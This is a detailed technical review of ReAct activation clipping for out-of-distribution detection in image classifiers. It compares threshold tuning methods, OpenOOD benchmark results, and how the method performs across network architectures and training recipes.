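Sun and colleagues chose p using generated images of Gaussian noise, drawing every pixel value at random from a normal distribution. They picked the p with the lowest FPR95 on these images, which was p = 90. This was also the best of the seven values on the test sets. Choosing p from the table above would have made the reported results too optimistic, because the table uses the test images. In practice, a developer also doesn't know what unfamiliar images will arrive.

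In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tune the clipping threshold on real photographs. They set aside 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR benchmarks and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for ImageNet. The software picks the setting with the highest AUROC on these images. Their classes don't overlap with those of the OOD test images, so using them is fairer than tuning on the test data. But both collections also supply test images, so the tuning images may resemble some of the test images more closely than a developer could expect in practice.

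Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, create unfamiliar images from the training set itself:

1. Remove some classes at random and train a new network on the rest.
2. Treat images from the removed classes as OOD and images from the remaining classes as ID.
3. Repeat with other random choices of classes.
4. Find the threshold with the highest average AUROC across these networks.
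5. Use that threshold with the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

Removing too few classes may not represent the variety of unfamiliar images, while removing too many may make the new networks too different from the original for the threshold to carry over. Mondal and colleagues tried several numbers of removed classes and compared the tuned detectors on fresh samples of images. For ImageNet, they removed between 50 and 300 classes, in steps of 50, with five random choices of classes for each number.

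The number of classes removed made little difference to ReAct's mean AUROC over five OOD test sets. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, it stayed between 86.14% and 86.66%, with no clear trend. On MobileNet-v2, it stayed between 81.16% and 81.54% with 50 to 250 classes removed. This is partly because AUROC changes slowly near the best threshold. In Sun and colleagues' results, AUROC varies by less than one point between clipping percentiles of p = 85 and p = 95, while FPR95 varies by four points.

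Mondal and colleagues compared their method with tuning on noise and on adversarial images, which are ID images with small pixel changes that increase the classifier's error. These are ReAct's AUROC values, averaged over the five or six test sets for each network:

| ID dataset and network | Noise | Adversarial images | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
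| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-v2 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 81.5 |

Held-out classes were the most dependable choice, never more than 0.6 points behind the best alternative. Noise did best on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the network Sun and colleagues had used it for, and gave the best results on four of its five test sets. But on CIFAR-100 it was 3.9 points behind. There it did best on textures and house numbers but badly on objects and handwritten digits. With CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set, its AUROC was 69.8%, compared with 78.2% for held-out classes. Noise contains no objects, so it may be a poor guide to images that resemble the training classes.

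Tuning on held-out classes also gave results close to tuning on OpenOOD's photographs. Across the four ID datasets, near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC differed by less than 0.7 points in six of eight comparisons. In the other two, far-OOD AUROC for ImageNet-200 and ImageNet was 1.4 and 1.0 points lower with held-out classes. This makes sense because the held-out classes resemble the remaining ones, while OpenOOD's tuning photographs come from one of the far-OOD test collections.

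Tuning on held-out classes requires extra training, with 30 additional networks for the ImageNet search. This is hard to justify for a method with a single threshold, because the gain over tuning on noise is often small or negative. The case is stronger for methods with more settings. VRA, by Xu and colleagues, also zeroes low activations and has three settings in the version that Mondal and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-100, its average AUROC was 68.7% when tuned on noise and 80.8% when tuned on held-out classes. ReAct has only one threshold, so it has less room to adapt to unrepresentative tuning data. Methods without a tunable threshold, such as the rank-based edit of Guglielmo and Masana, avoid this problem.

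### One threshold or one for each unit

A shared threshold can be too high for some units and too low for others. Suppose one unit's activations on ID images have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while another's have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With c = 1, an activation of 0.9 in the first unit passes unchanged, although it is seven standard deviations above that unit's mean. If the second unit's activations are roughly normal, clipping lowers them on about 40% of ID images.

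Xu and colleagues tested VRA on a DenseNet-101 with shared thresholds and with separate thresholds for each unit. The shared thresholds were 0.5 (lower) and 1.5 (upper). The separate thresholds were the 60th and 95th percentiles of each unit's own activations, and they reduced average FPR95 from 19.44% to 17.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.35% to 47.12% on CIFAR-100.

The CIFAR-100 result may overstate the benefit. In another table, Xu and colleagues list 47.12% for VRA with ODIN and 53.24% for VRA with the energy score. If they tested the fixed thresholds with the energy score, the like-for-like gain is about 3 points instead of 9. The comparison also changes two things at once, because 0.5 and 1.5 need not be the 60th and 95th percentiles of the pooled activations. VRA also removes low activations, so the gain may not come from the upper threshold, the only one ReAct has.

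Zhu and colleagues' method needs no ID images to set its limits. Its average FPR95 was 2.4 to 5.9 points lower than ReAct's on each of the seven combinations of network and ID dataset they tested. They also report that it slightly improves classification accuracy.

Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *TSRE*, found a less consistent advantage. They compared ReAct with Zhu and colleagues' method, BATS, and with LAPS and TSRE, two methods that adjust the width of the range for each unit. LAPS, which some of the same researchers proposed in 2024, bases the width on how the unit's mean and standard deviation compare with the average unit's. TSRE also bases it on how well the unit separates the known classes, how active it is and how skewed its activations are. The table gives average FPR95 with the energy score.

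| Method | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, MobileNet-v2 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32.68 | 41.18 | 50.18 | 59.93 |
| BATS | 30.16 | 41.90 | 53.11 | 57.48 |
| LAPS | 23.68 | 29.05 | 34.99 | 56.17 |
| TSRE | 20.85 | 26.29 | 27.60 | 52.05 |

BATS did slightly worse than ReAct on ResNet-18 and about 3 points worse on MobileNet-v2. Zhu and colleagues had reported an FPR95 of 41.09% for BATS on MobileNet-v2, 12 points lower than in this table, so a method's setup can matter more than whether it uses one threshold or many. The large gains came only when the width of the range also varied between units. Even then, ReAct's single threshold sometimes did better. On the Textures images with ResNet-18, its FPR95 was 40.35%, compared with 42.41% for LAPS and 44.91% for TSRE.

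Setting a separate threshold for each unit also requires more data if the thresholds are percentiles of recorded activations. With 1,000 ID images and 2,048 units, about 102,400 activations lie above a shared 95th percentile, but only about 50 of each unit's activations lie above that unit's own 95th percentile. A few unusual images can therefore shift a unit's threshold noticeably while hardly affecting the shared one.

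## Do the gains hold on standardised benchmarks?

On OpenOOD v1.5, clipping clearly improves the detection of far-OOD images for ImageNet, but it helps much less with near-OOD images and brings no gain on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues tested ReAct on one selection of OOD sets, and other researchers often used different ones. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the test sets used by more than 100 recent papers, which makes it hard to compare results between papers.

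### What OpenOOD v1.5 standardises

For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues fix the ID dataset, the network, the OOD test sets and the images used for tuning. They also keep the classes of any OOD training images separate from those of the OOD test images. The first version of OpenOOD let these classes overlap, which turned detection into ordinary classification for methods that train on OOD images.

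| ID dataset | Network | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, three training runs | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, three training runs | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18, three training runs | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, one pretrained network | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

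ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet that needs less computing power. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand, and OpenImage-O comes from Open Images, a large photo collection.

Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also left out LSUN-Resize because its images contain artefacts that make detection trivial. Sun and colleagues had found that clipping helped on that set.

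### Near-OOD and far-OOD results

The table gives the AUROC of the energy score, with the standard deviation over three training runs where available. The CIFAR-100 near-OOD figure with clipping is the average of Guglielmo and Masana's results on two datasets.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD, no clipping | Near-OOD, clipping | Far-OOD, no clipping | Far-OOD, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 87.11 ± 0.61 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | 90.42 ± 1.41 |
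| CIFAR-100 | 80.91 ± 0.08 | 80.77 | 79.77 ± 0.61 | 80.39 ± 0.49 |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.50 ± 0.05 | 81.87 ± 0.98 | 90.86 ± 0.21 | 92.31 ± 0.56 |
| ImageNet | 75.89 | 77.38 | 89.47 | 93.67 |

On ImageNet, clipping raised far-OOD AUROC by 4.2 points and near-OOD AUROC by 1.5. These figures come from a single network, so they have no standard deviation, but the far-OOD gain is about three times the largest standard deviation elsewhere in the table. On ImageNet-200, far-OOD AUROC rose by 1.45 points, which is also well above the variation between runs.

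The other differences are too small to count as gains. On CIFAR-10, clipping lowered both averages by 0.5 and 0.8 points, within about one standard deviation. The 0.6-point far-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 is about as large as the standard deviations.

These comparisons are rough, because both scores come from the same three networks. A network that is poor at detection lowers both averages, so the scores' separate deviations can hide a small but consistent difference between them. A fairer test would compare the two scores network by network.

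Clipping also made the near-OOD results on ImageNet-200 vary more between networks. The standard deviation across three networks rose from 0.05 to 0.98 points. A developer who tests clipping on a single network of this kind could see either a small gain or a loss.

Guglielmo and Masana report FPR95 averaged over all the OOD sets, with OOD images as the positive class. Clipping lowered it from 50.46% to 42.46% on ImageNet, from 45.01% to 42.10% on ImageNet-200 and from 56.26% to 54.93% on CIFAR-100, but raised it from 48.24% to 51.12% on CIFAR-10. Their AUROC figures for these networks match OpenOOD's exactly, so their results add detail to the same measurements and don't replicate them separately.

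### The ImageNet gain by test set

In *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) reran the ImageNet benchmark with two pretrained ResNets. They treated ID images as positive, as Sun and colleagues did in the ReAct paper, so the two papers' FPR95 values are comparable. Tuning on OpenOOD's photographs gave a clipping percentile of 95 for both networks. The table shows the energy score before and after clipping.

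| OOD set | ResNet-50 AUROC | ResNet-50 FPR95 | ResNet-101 AUROC | ResNet-101 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 72.35 → 73.08 | 83.82 → 80.47 | 74.38 → 74.41 | 80.58 → 78.27 |
| NINCO (near) | 79.70 → 81.71 | 77.56 → 70.43 | 81.81 → 83.27 | 73.43 → 68.07 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 90.61 → 96.32 | 53.83 → 19.96 | 88.23 → 95.62 | 58.34 → 23.05 |
| Textures (far) | 86.74 → 91.62 | 52.23 → 41.44 | 87.87 → 92.40 | 47.34 → 36.99 |
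| OpenImage-O (far) | 89.15 → 91.88 | 57.09 → 41.33 | 89.24 → 92.56 | 55.57 → 39.51 |
| Average | 83.71 → 86.92 | 64.91 → 50.72 | 84.31 → 87.65 | 63.05 → 49.18 |

The original ImageNet result replicates well on the same images. On iNaturalist, Kim and colleagues' FPR95 values for ResNet-50 are within two points of Sun and colleagues', both with and without clipping. The average gain is about half as large, 14 points instead of 27, mainly because OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark leaves out SUN and Places, where clipping had helped greatly, and adds two near-OOD sets, where it helps little.

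On SSB-hard, whether clipping improves FPR95 depends on how the metric is defined. With ID images as positive, clipping lowered FPR95 by 3.4 points on ResNet-50, so a detector set to accept 95% of ImageNet images accepts slightly fewer SSB-hard images. With OOD images as positive, Guglielmo and Masana list a rise from 76.54% to 77.55%, which means that a detector set to catch 95% of SSB-hard images rejects slightly more ImageNet images.

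Guglielmo and Masana's edit that only lowers activations helped on the same datasets, with the gains in the same order. It raised AUROC by 3.12 points on iNaturalist, 2.86 on Textures, 1.84 on OpenImage-O, 1.61 on NINCO and 0.64 on SSB-hard. The pattern therefore holds for two different ways of lowering large activations. Images that resemble the training classes probably produce more typical activations, so there is less excess to remove.

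Zöngür and colleagues suggest that directions that hardly affect the logits may also contribute to weak near-OOD results. Activation shaping worked better on near-OOD images once they removed those directions. Zhang and colleagues also point out that researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD images.

### Replications on CIFAR and with other networks

The original gain on CIFAR-100 did not carry over to OpenOOD's networks. Both benchmarks include SVHN, Textures and Places365. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, clipping lowered the average FPR95 on these three datasets from 83.3% to 70.4%. Kim and colleagues, using the same definition of FPR95 and a ResNet-18 released with OpenOOD, found 78.2% without clipping and 78.1% with it. Since the OOD datasets are the same, the difference must come mostly from the trained networks or the clipping thresholds.

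On CIFAR-10, whether clipping helps or hurts detection on a given dataset depends on the network. Sun and colleagues found that it improved detection on SVHN and slightly worsened it on Places365. Kim and colleagues found the reverse, with FPR95 rising from 44.37% to 53.55% on SVHN and falling by 1.2 points on Places365. Their average FPR95 rose from 40.38% to 43.44%, even though they had tuned the clipping percentile to 99, the mildest of the three options.

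The DenseNet-101 results in Xu and colleagues' paper on VRA are similarly weak. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell by only 0.1 points, and the values are the same as Sun and Li's. Average AUROC rose from 94.57% to 95.30%, but only because it rose by 6 points on Textures, while it fell on the other five sets.

On CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues found that clipping lowered the DenseNet's FPR95 from 68.45% to 65.86%. Sun and Li started from the same figure but found a fall of 6.2 points, more than twice as large, perhaps because the two teams set the threshold differently. In Xu and colleagues' results, clipping helped on four of the six sets, but on LSUN-Crop it raised FPR95 from 14.72% to 25.55%, a larger loss than Sun and colleagues saw with ResNet-18.

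Clipping does not always produce a large gain, even on ResNets trained on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues also list results for a ResNetv2-101, the type of network Huang and Li used when they assembled the four original ImageNet test sets. On those sets, clipping lowered its average FPR95 only from 71.03% to 67.30%. FPR95 fell by 15 points on iNaturalist but changed by 0.1 points or less on each of the other three sets. AUROC on Textures fell from 75.79% to 70.53%.

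### Training on altered images

Developers often alter training images at random so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant details. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such data augmentation also helps detection. They applied ReAct to ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with six kinds of augmentation:

| Training | Change to the training images | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | ID accuracy |
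|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none beyond the usual | 77.38 | 93.67 | 76.18 |
| StyleAugment | repainted in the style of artworks | 76.70 | 91.88 | 74.68 |
| RandAugment | random rotations, colour changes and similar edits | 78.30 | 93.50 | 76.90 |
| AugMix | several altered copies blended together | 79.94 | 93.70 | 77.63 |
| DeepAugment | distorted by another neural network | 78.43 | 92.12 | 76.77 |
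| PixMix | mixed with fractals and other patterns | 79.12 | 91.59 | 77.44 |
| RegMixup | pairs of images blended together | 77.68 | 92.45 | 76.68 |

AugMix gave the best result, raising near-OOD AUROC by 2.6 points without affecting far-OOD AUROC. That near-OOD gain is larger than the 1.5 points that clipping adds to the energy score on the standard network. Augmentation therefore helps most on near-OOD images, where clipping is weakest. The other five kinds of augmentation all lowered far-OOD AUROC, by 0.2 to 2.1 points.

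AugMix also improved MSP, but by only 1.5 points on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentation and post-hoc methods complement each other. They only partly establish this for clipping, because they don't list the unclipped energy score for the augmented networks, so the extra benefit over MSP could come from the energy score rather than from clipping.

They suggest that more varied training images teach a network to rely on features that really belong to a class, rather than incidental ones it might otherwise learn, such as fine-grained patterns that accompany the class. Unfamiliar images can trigger incidental features too, so if this is right, a network trained with augmentation should respond less to unfamiliar images. This fits the near-OOD gains but not the far-OOD losses.

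### Familiar classes under changed conditions

In its full-spectrum benchmarks, which most detectors handle poorly, OpenOOD also counts changed images of the known classes as ID:

- 10,000 corrupted images, for example blurred or noisy ones, drawn from 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity
- ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes in other styles
- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs

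ImageNet-200 uses only the corrupted and newly collected images from its own classes. The AUROC values below are averages of the per-set results in Guglielmo and Masana's paper.

| ID dataset and OOD group | MSP | Energy, no clipping | Energy, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 60.8 | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 72.3 | 73.4 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 54.4 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
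| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 66.1 | 64.6 | 67.7 |

On ImageNet, clipping helped more in this test than in the standard one. It added 9.4 points instead of 4.2 on far-OOD images, and 3.3 instead of 1.5 on near-OOD images. This may be because changed images of known classes get low energy scores, so many OOD images rank above them. Clipping can correct some of these rankings by lowering the OOD scores.

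When the changed images counted as in-distribution, AUROC with clipping on ImageNet was lower than in the standard test, by 10.9 points for far-OOD images and 17.5 points for near-OOD images. On near-OOD images, clipping did slightly worse than plain maximum softmax probability (MSP).

On ImageNet-200, near-OOD detection was no better than chance, with or without clipping. On SSB-hard, AUROC was 47.6% without clipping and 47.3% with it, so a random unfamiliar image scored higher than a random image of a known class slightly more than half the time. Results are probably worse on ImageNet-200 than on ImageNet because changed images make up a much larger share of its in-distribution test images. It has far fewer ordinary test images but keeps all of ImageNet-R.

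If a developer sets ReAct's detection threshold λ to accept 95% of ordinary ID images, it may not accept 95% of blurred ones. A system that uses ReAct outdoors or with a new camera could therefore reject many images it should accept. Checking this requires a sample of images taken under the new conditions.

### Clipping among current methods

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, ReAct ranked second among the post-hoc methods for both near-OOD and far-OOD images, behind ASH, which removes small activations and enlarges the rest. Several methods have since overtaken ReAct on ResNets. SCALE enlarges all of an image's activations by a common factor, AdaSCALE adapts that factor further to each image, and Anti-coh reduces it when many activations count against the predicted class. The table shows average AUROC in tests by Kim and colleagues, who developed Anti-coh.

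| Method | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.21 | 81.19 | 89.51 | 77.95 |
| Energy | 83.71 | 84.31 | 89.64 | 79.48 |
| ReAct | 86.92 | 87.65 | 89.32 | 79.56 |
| VRA | 87.69 | 88.13 | 89.39 | 79.92 |
| ASH-S | 89.53 | 89.68 | 85.23 | 80.87 |
| SCALE | 90.24 | 90.37 | 86.21 | 80.64 |
| AdaSCALE-L | 89.81 | 90.03 | 83.08 | 81.64 |
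| Anti-coh | 90.65 | 90.62 | 91.62 | 79.38 |

Kim and colleagues compared 13 methods on ResNet-50, and ReAct ranked ninth. The best method, Anti-coh, beat ReAct by 4.6 points on near-OOD images and 3.1 points on far-OOD images. The penultimate activations of a ResNet-50 therefore contain more information about near-OOD images than capping them can extract.

The ranking is different on CIFAR-10, where ASH-S, SCALE and AdaSCALE-L all scored 3 to 6 points below ReAct, and ReAct scored only 0.3 points below the plain energy score. ReAct has a smaller effect than the other three methods, whether activation shaping helps or hurts.

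Rankings also change with the benchmark. Gao and colleagues compared ReAct with LAPS, which sets a separate range for each unit, on the original test sets. On ResNet-50, LAPS had an FPR95 nine points lower than ReAct's. In Kim and colleagues' tests, LAPS was slightly worse, at 52.15% compared with 50.72% for ReAct.

Most of these methods run at nearly the same speed. When Guglielmo and Masana timed them on a ResNet-18, clipping took about 1% longer than the energy score alone, and SCALE took about 5% longer. AdaSCALE is slower because it needs a backward pass through the network for each image.

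## On which networks and datasets does clipping help or fail?

Clipping helps most convolutional networks trained on ImageNet but badly harms a few. Xu and colleagues compared ten networks on the four original ImageNet test sets. The table gives average FPR95, treating ID images as positive, and includes MSP for comparison.

| Network | MSP | Energy, no clipping | Energy, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
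| ResNet-18 | 69.70 | 58.59 | 36.36 |
| ResNet-34 | 68.84 | 57.20 | 32.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 66.95 | 58.40 | 31.43 |
| ResNet-101 | 64.70 | 54.84 | 31.68 |
| ResNet-152 | 61.35 | 50.39 | 26.57 |
| RegNet | 65.37 | 59.46 | 34.65 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 57.57 | 75.29 | 48.28 |
| MobileNetV3 | 67.99 | 60.49 | 60.72 |
| VGG-16 | 67.94 | 54.33 | 67.81 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 65.92 | 50.49 | 59.02 |

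Clipping lowered FPR95 by 22 to 27 points on the ResNets, RegNet and EfficientNetV2, and made no difference on MobileNetV3. On VGG-16, an older network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, it raised FPR95 by 13.5 points, which left the energy score no better than MSP. The unclipped energy score had worked better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, so adding clipping by default would have made a fairly good detector worse.

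On EfficientNetV2, the unclipped energy score did far worse than MSP, and much of the gain from clipping made up that difference. The gain over the unclipped score looks as impressive as the one on ResNet-50, but compared with MSP, clipping with the energy score lowered FPR95 by 9 points on EfficientNetV2 and by 36 on ResNet-50.

### VGG-16 and MobileNetV3

Xu and colleagues point out that clipping failed on VGG-16 with or without batch normalisation. This is only an indirect test of whether batch normalisation matters, because the standard VGG-16 with batch normalisation uses it only in the convolutional layers, not in the fully connected layer that ReAct clips.

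That layer may be part of the explanation. In ResNets, RegNet and EfficientNetV2, the penultimate activations are averages over all positions in the image, and they go straight into the final linear layer. VGG-16 and MobileNetV3 have an extra fully connected hidden layer in between, and ReAct clips that layer's output instead. This difference fits all ten results and the gain on MobileNet-v2, which doesn't have the extra layer. But the three networks that didn't benefit differ from the others in many ways, and nobody has isolated the effect of this difference.

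The extra layer could matter because of how it affects the threshold. In a fully connected ReLU layer, a large share of the activations may be zero. If 80% are zero, a cap at the 90th percentile clips half of the nonzero activations, which removes much of the evidence the classifier uses. Capping doesn't necessarily fail on VGG-16, though. VRA, which caps large activations and also sets small ones to zero, lowered the network's FPR95 to 32.99%.

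*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* applied clipping at the 90th percentile to nine scores on VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks. It measured AUGRC, the risk of accepting an image that the network gets wrong, averaged over all acceptance thresholds. Clipping raised the average risk for every score on both architectures. With VGG-13, clipped scores reached the leading group of methods in 8 of 36 comparisons, all of them on CIFAR-100 or a version of it with broader classes. These results are not directly comparable with FPR95, because AUGRC also counts misclassified ID images as failures, but they are evidence against clipping by default on small networks.

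### Networks whose last activations can be negative

Many newer networks have no ReLU before the final linear layer, so their penultimate activations can be negative. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet networks, and only two of them, a RegNet and ResNet-152, have activations that are never negative.

This weakens one argument for clipping. If every activation lies between 0 and c, the logit for class k can't exceed

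$$b_k + c\sum_i \max(w_{k,i},\,0)$$

This limit no longer holds when activations are negative. A unit with an activation of −3 and a weight of −2 adds 6 to the logit, and ReAct does not change that activation because it only caps high values.

Clipping is also harder to justify in a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. Its last step before the classifier is usually layer normalisation, which rescales each image's activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and then applies a learned scale and offset. This already limits the overall size of the activation vector, although a few units can still be much larger than the rest. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) plotted individual activations and found that OOD images produced occasional spikes above the ReAct threshold in a convolutional network. In a vision transformer, the activations were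 spread symmetrically, with no clear separation between ID and OOD images.

Clipping nevertheless improved AUROC on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, and ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Guglielmo and Masana tested clipping on OpenOOD's ImageNet test sets and tuned the threshold on held-out OOD images.

| Network | AUROC, no clipping | AUROC, clipping | FPR95, no clipping | FPR95, clipping |
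|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.03 | 87.15 | 50.46 | 42.46 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76 | 84.27 | 72.29 | 49.01 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.36 | 77.87 | 83.03 | 69.45 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.36 | 80.85 | 93.29 | 64.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.35 | 79.12 | 88.48 | 66.15 |

Clipping raised AUROC on ConvNeXt-B by 21.5 points, seven times the gain on ResNet-50. AUROC on ConvNeXt-B was 59% before clipping, not far above chance, which left a lot of room for improvement. With clipping on both networks, AUROC was still 6 points lower on ConvNeXt-B than on ResNet-50.

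### A large gain and a good final score

Zhao and colleagues compared eight ImageNet networks and included MSP, so readers can tell useful gains from those that only make up for a poor baseline. They clipped at the 90th percentile throughout, averaged results over eight OOD sets, and treated ID images as the positive class. Swin is another kind of vision transformer. MLP-Mixer applies small fully connected networks alternately across image patches and across channels, without convolutions or attention.

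| Network | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: energy | AUROC: energy, clipped | FPR95: MSP | FPR95: energy | FPR95: energy, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.26 | 81.01 | 86.54 | 69.30 | 60.97 | 42.29 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 77.41 | 82.83 | 85.37 | 72.58 | 61.40 | 54.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.40 | 67.65 | 76.86 | 69.84 | 73.96 | 73.82 |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.40 | 70.11 | 81.07 | 70.59 | 74.89 | 76.16 |
| Swin-S | 80.89 | 75.95 | 85.10 | 65.12 | 66.56 | 58.07 |
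| Swin-B | 77.26 | 60.14 | 80.10 | 69.45 | 79.53 | 70.23 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 80.31 | 78.42 | 77.18 | 70.66 | 87.86 | 90.13 |
| MLP-Mixer-L | 79.93 | 79.01 | 78.32 | 71.63 | 84.60 | 89.03 |

The clipped energy score beat MSP on both AUROC and FPR95 for only three of the eight networks (ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Swin-S). On ViT-B/16, clipping raised the energy score's AUROC by 9.2 points, but MSP still did better on both measures. On Swin-B, clipping raised AUROC by 20 points, which put it less than 3 points above MSP, but its FPR95 was slightly higher than MSP's.

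The two measures give different results for the vision transformers. On ViT-B/16, clipping raised AUROC by 9.2 points but barely changed FPR95. When ID images are the positive class, the lowest-scoring 5% of them set the threshold, so clipping can improve the ranking of most other images without lowering FPR95 much. When OOD images are the positive class, the highest-scoring OOD images set the threshold instead. This may partly explain why Guglielmo and Masana found a 22-point fall in FPR95 on the same architecture.

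The source of the trained network also matters. Yang and colleagues measured much higher AUROCs for the unclipped energy score on their copies of ViT-B/16 (79.3%) and Swin-B (84.0%). Clipping added less than 3 points to each, raising them to 81.8% and 86.7%, both higher than MSP. Across the three papers, the AUROC for ViT-B/16 ranges from 67.7% to 79.3% without clipping and from 76.9% to 81.8% with it. The reported gains for transformers therefore differ mostly because the unclipped energy scores perform differently.

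Clipping made detection slightly worse on both MLP-Mixers. With the smaller one, AUROC and FPR95 worsened on six of the eight OOD sets. The exceptions were handwritten digits and ImageNet-O, a set of images that ResNet-50 misclassifies with high confidence.

The energy score seems to be the main problem on these networks. Zhao and colleagues' settings for ODIN on ImageNet give the same results as using the largest logit alone. On MLP-Mixer-B, the largest logit had an FPR95 of 65.0%, compared with 87.9% for energy. The energy score is the largest logit minus the logarithm of the MSP, so it adds a term that grows as the network becomes less confident, up to about 6.9 with 1,000 classes. If the largest logits are only moderately higher on ID images than on OOD images, this term can cancel the difference. Capping the activations doesn't remove the term, and may increase it by bringing the logits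 closer together. Changing the score would therefore help more than clipping on these networks.

### The same architecture with different training

A network's architecture isn't enough to predict the result. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Average detection improved with network accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50, which labels 76.19% of ImageNet images correctly, and then declined slightly.

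The decline was large for ReAct and SCALE but negligible for some other detectors. Krumpl and colleagues link it to strong regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training images too closely. Examples include blending pairs of images, pasting patches of one image into another, and using the newer training recipe from TorchVision, PyTorch's image library. These techniques compress the activations, push more of them close to zero, and narrow the range of the largest logits, which makes ID and OOD images harder to tell apart. Replacing an older ResNet-50 with a more accurate one can therefore weaken a clipping detector that used to work well.

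Similar networks also gave different results in Xu and colleagues' paper. On the ResNetv2-101 discussed earlier, clipping left FPR95 on Textures at about 80.8%. On BiT, a network from the same ResNetv2 family, clipping lowered FPR95 on Textures from 73.91% to 50.25% and average FPR95 across four test sets from 79.68% to 61.38%.

The widest disagreement concerns a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues list an average FPR95 of 26.45% with clipping, almost the same as without it. Zhao and colleagues used the DenseNet that Sun and Li had released, and found that clipping raised FPR95 from 31.72% to 82.00%. Their average covers the same six test sets and two more, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Adding those two sets would raise Xu and colleagues' average only to about 45%, even if the detector accepted every image in them. The rest of the gap probably comes from how Zhao and colleagues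 applied the cap, since the same percentile can produce different thresholds if two programs record activations at different points.

### The activation profile of CIFAR-10

The skewed Gaussian model behind ReAct assumes that OOD images have more very large activations than ID images. Guglielmo and Masana ranked activations by size and found that this holds for the ImageNet ResNet-50 but not for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where the largest activations are smaller for OOD images than for ID images.

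When activations above the threshold are more common on ID images than on OOD images, the density condition for a useful cap does not hold, and clipping removes more from the ID images. Suppose an ID image's two largest activations are 3 and 2, an OOD image's are 2 and 1.5, and all others are below 1. A cap at 1 removes a total of 3 from the ID image but only 1.5 from the OOD image. If the weights are similar, the ID score falls further, whereas a useful cap would lower the OOD score more.

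This also helps explain why Guglielmo and Masana's edit that only lowers activations improved AUROC on CIFAR-10, while clipping lowered it by 0.7 points. Their edit's limits depend on rank, so it mostly leaves an ordinary ID image's strong activations unchanged.

The loss from clipping on CIFAR-10 varied across out-of-distribution datasets. Averaged over three training runs, AUROC fell from 91.8% to 89.1% on house numbers but rose from 89.3% to 90.4% on Places365. On house numbers, the standard deviation between runs grew from 1.0 to 3.2 points, so the harm varies considerably from one trained network to another.

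The profile suggests that clipping may fail, but it isn't enough to predict failure. The ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 have the same kind of profile as the one for CIFAR-10, yet clipping raised their AUROC by 0.4 and 0.6 points. Guglielmo and Masana infer from the similar profiles that the profile depends more on the network than on the dataset. Clipping may have helped on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 because ID scores there vary about twice as much as OOD scores. Many ID images score so high that their scores can drop a lot without falling below that of any OOD image. On CIFAR-10, ID scores vary slightly less than OOD scores, so they have less room to drop.

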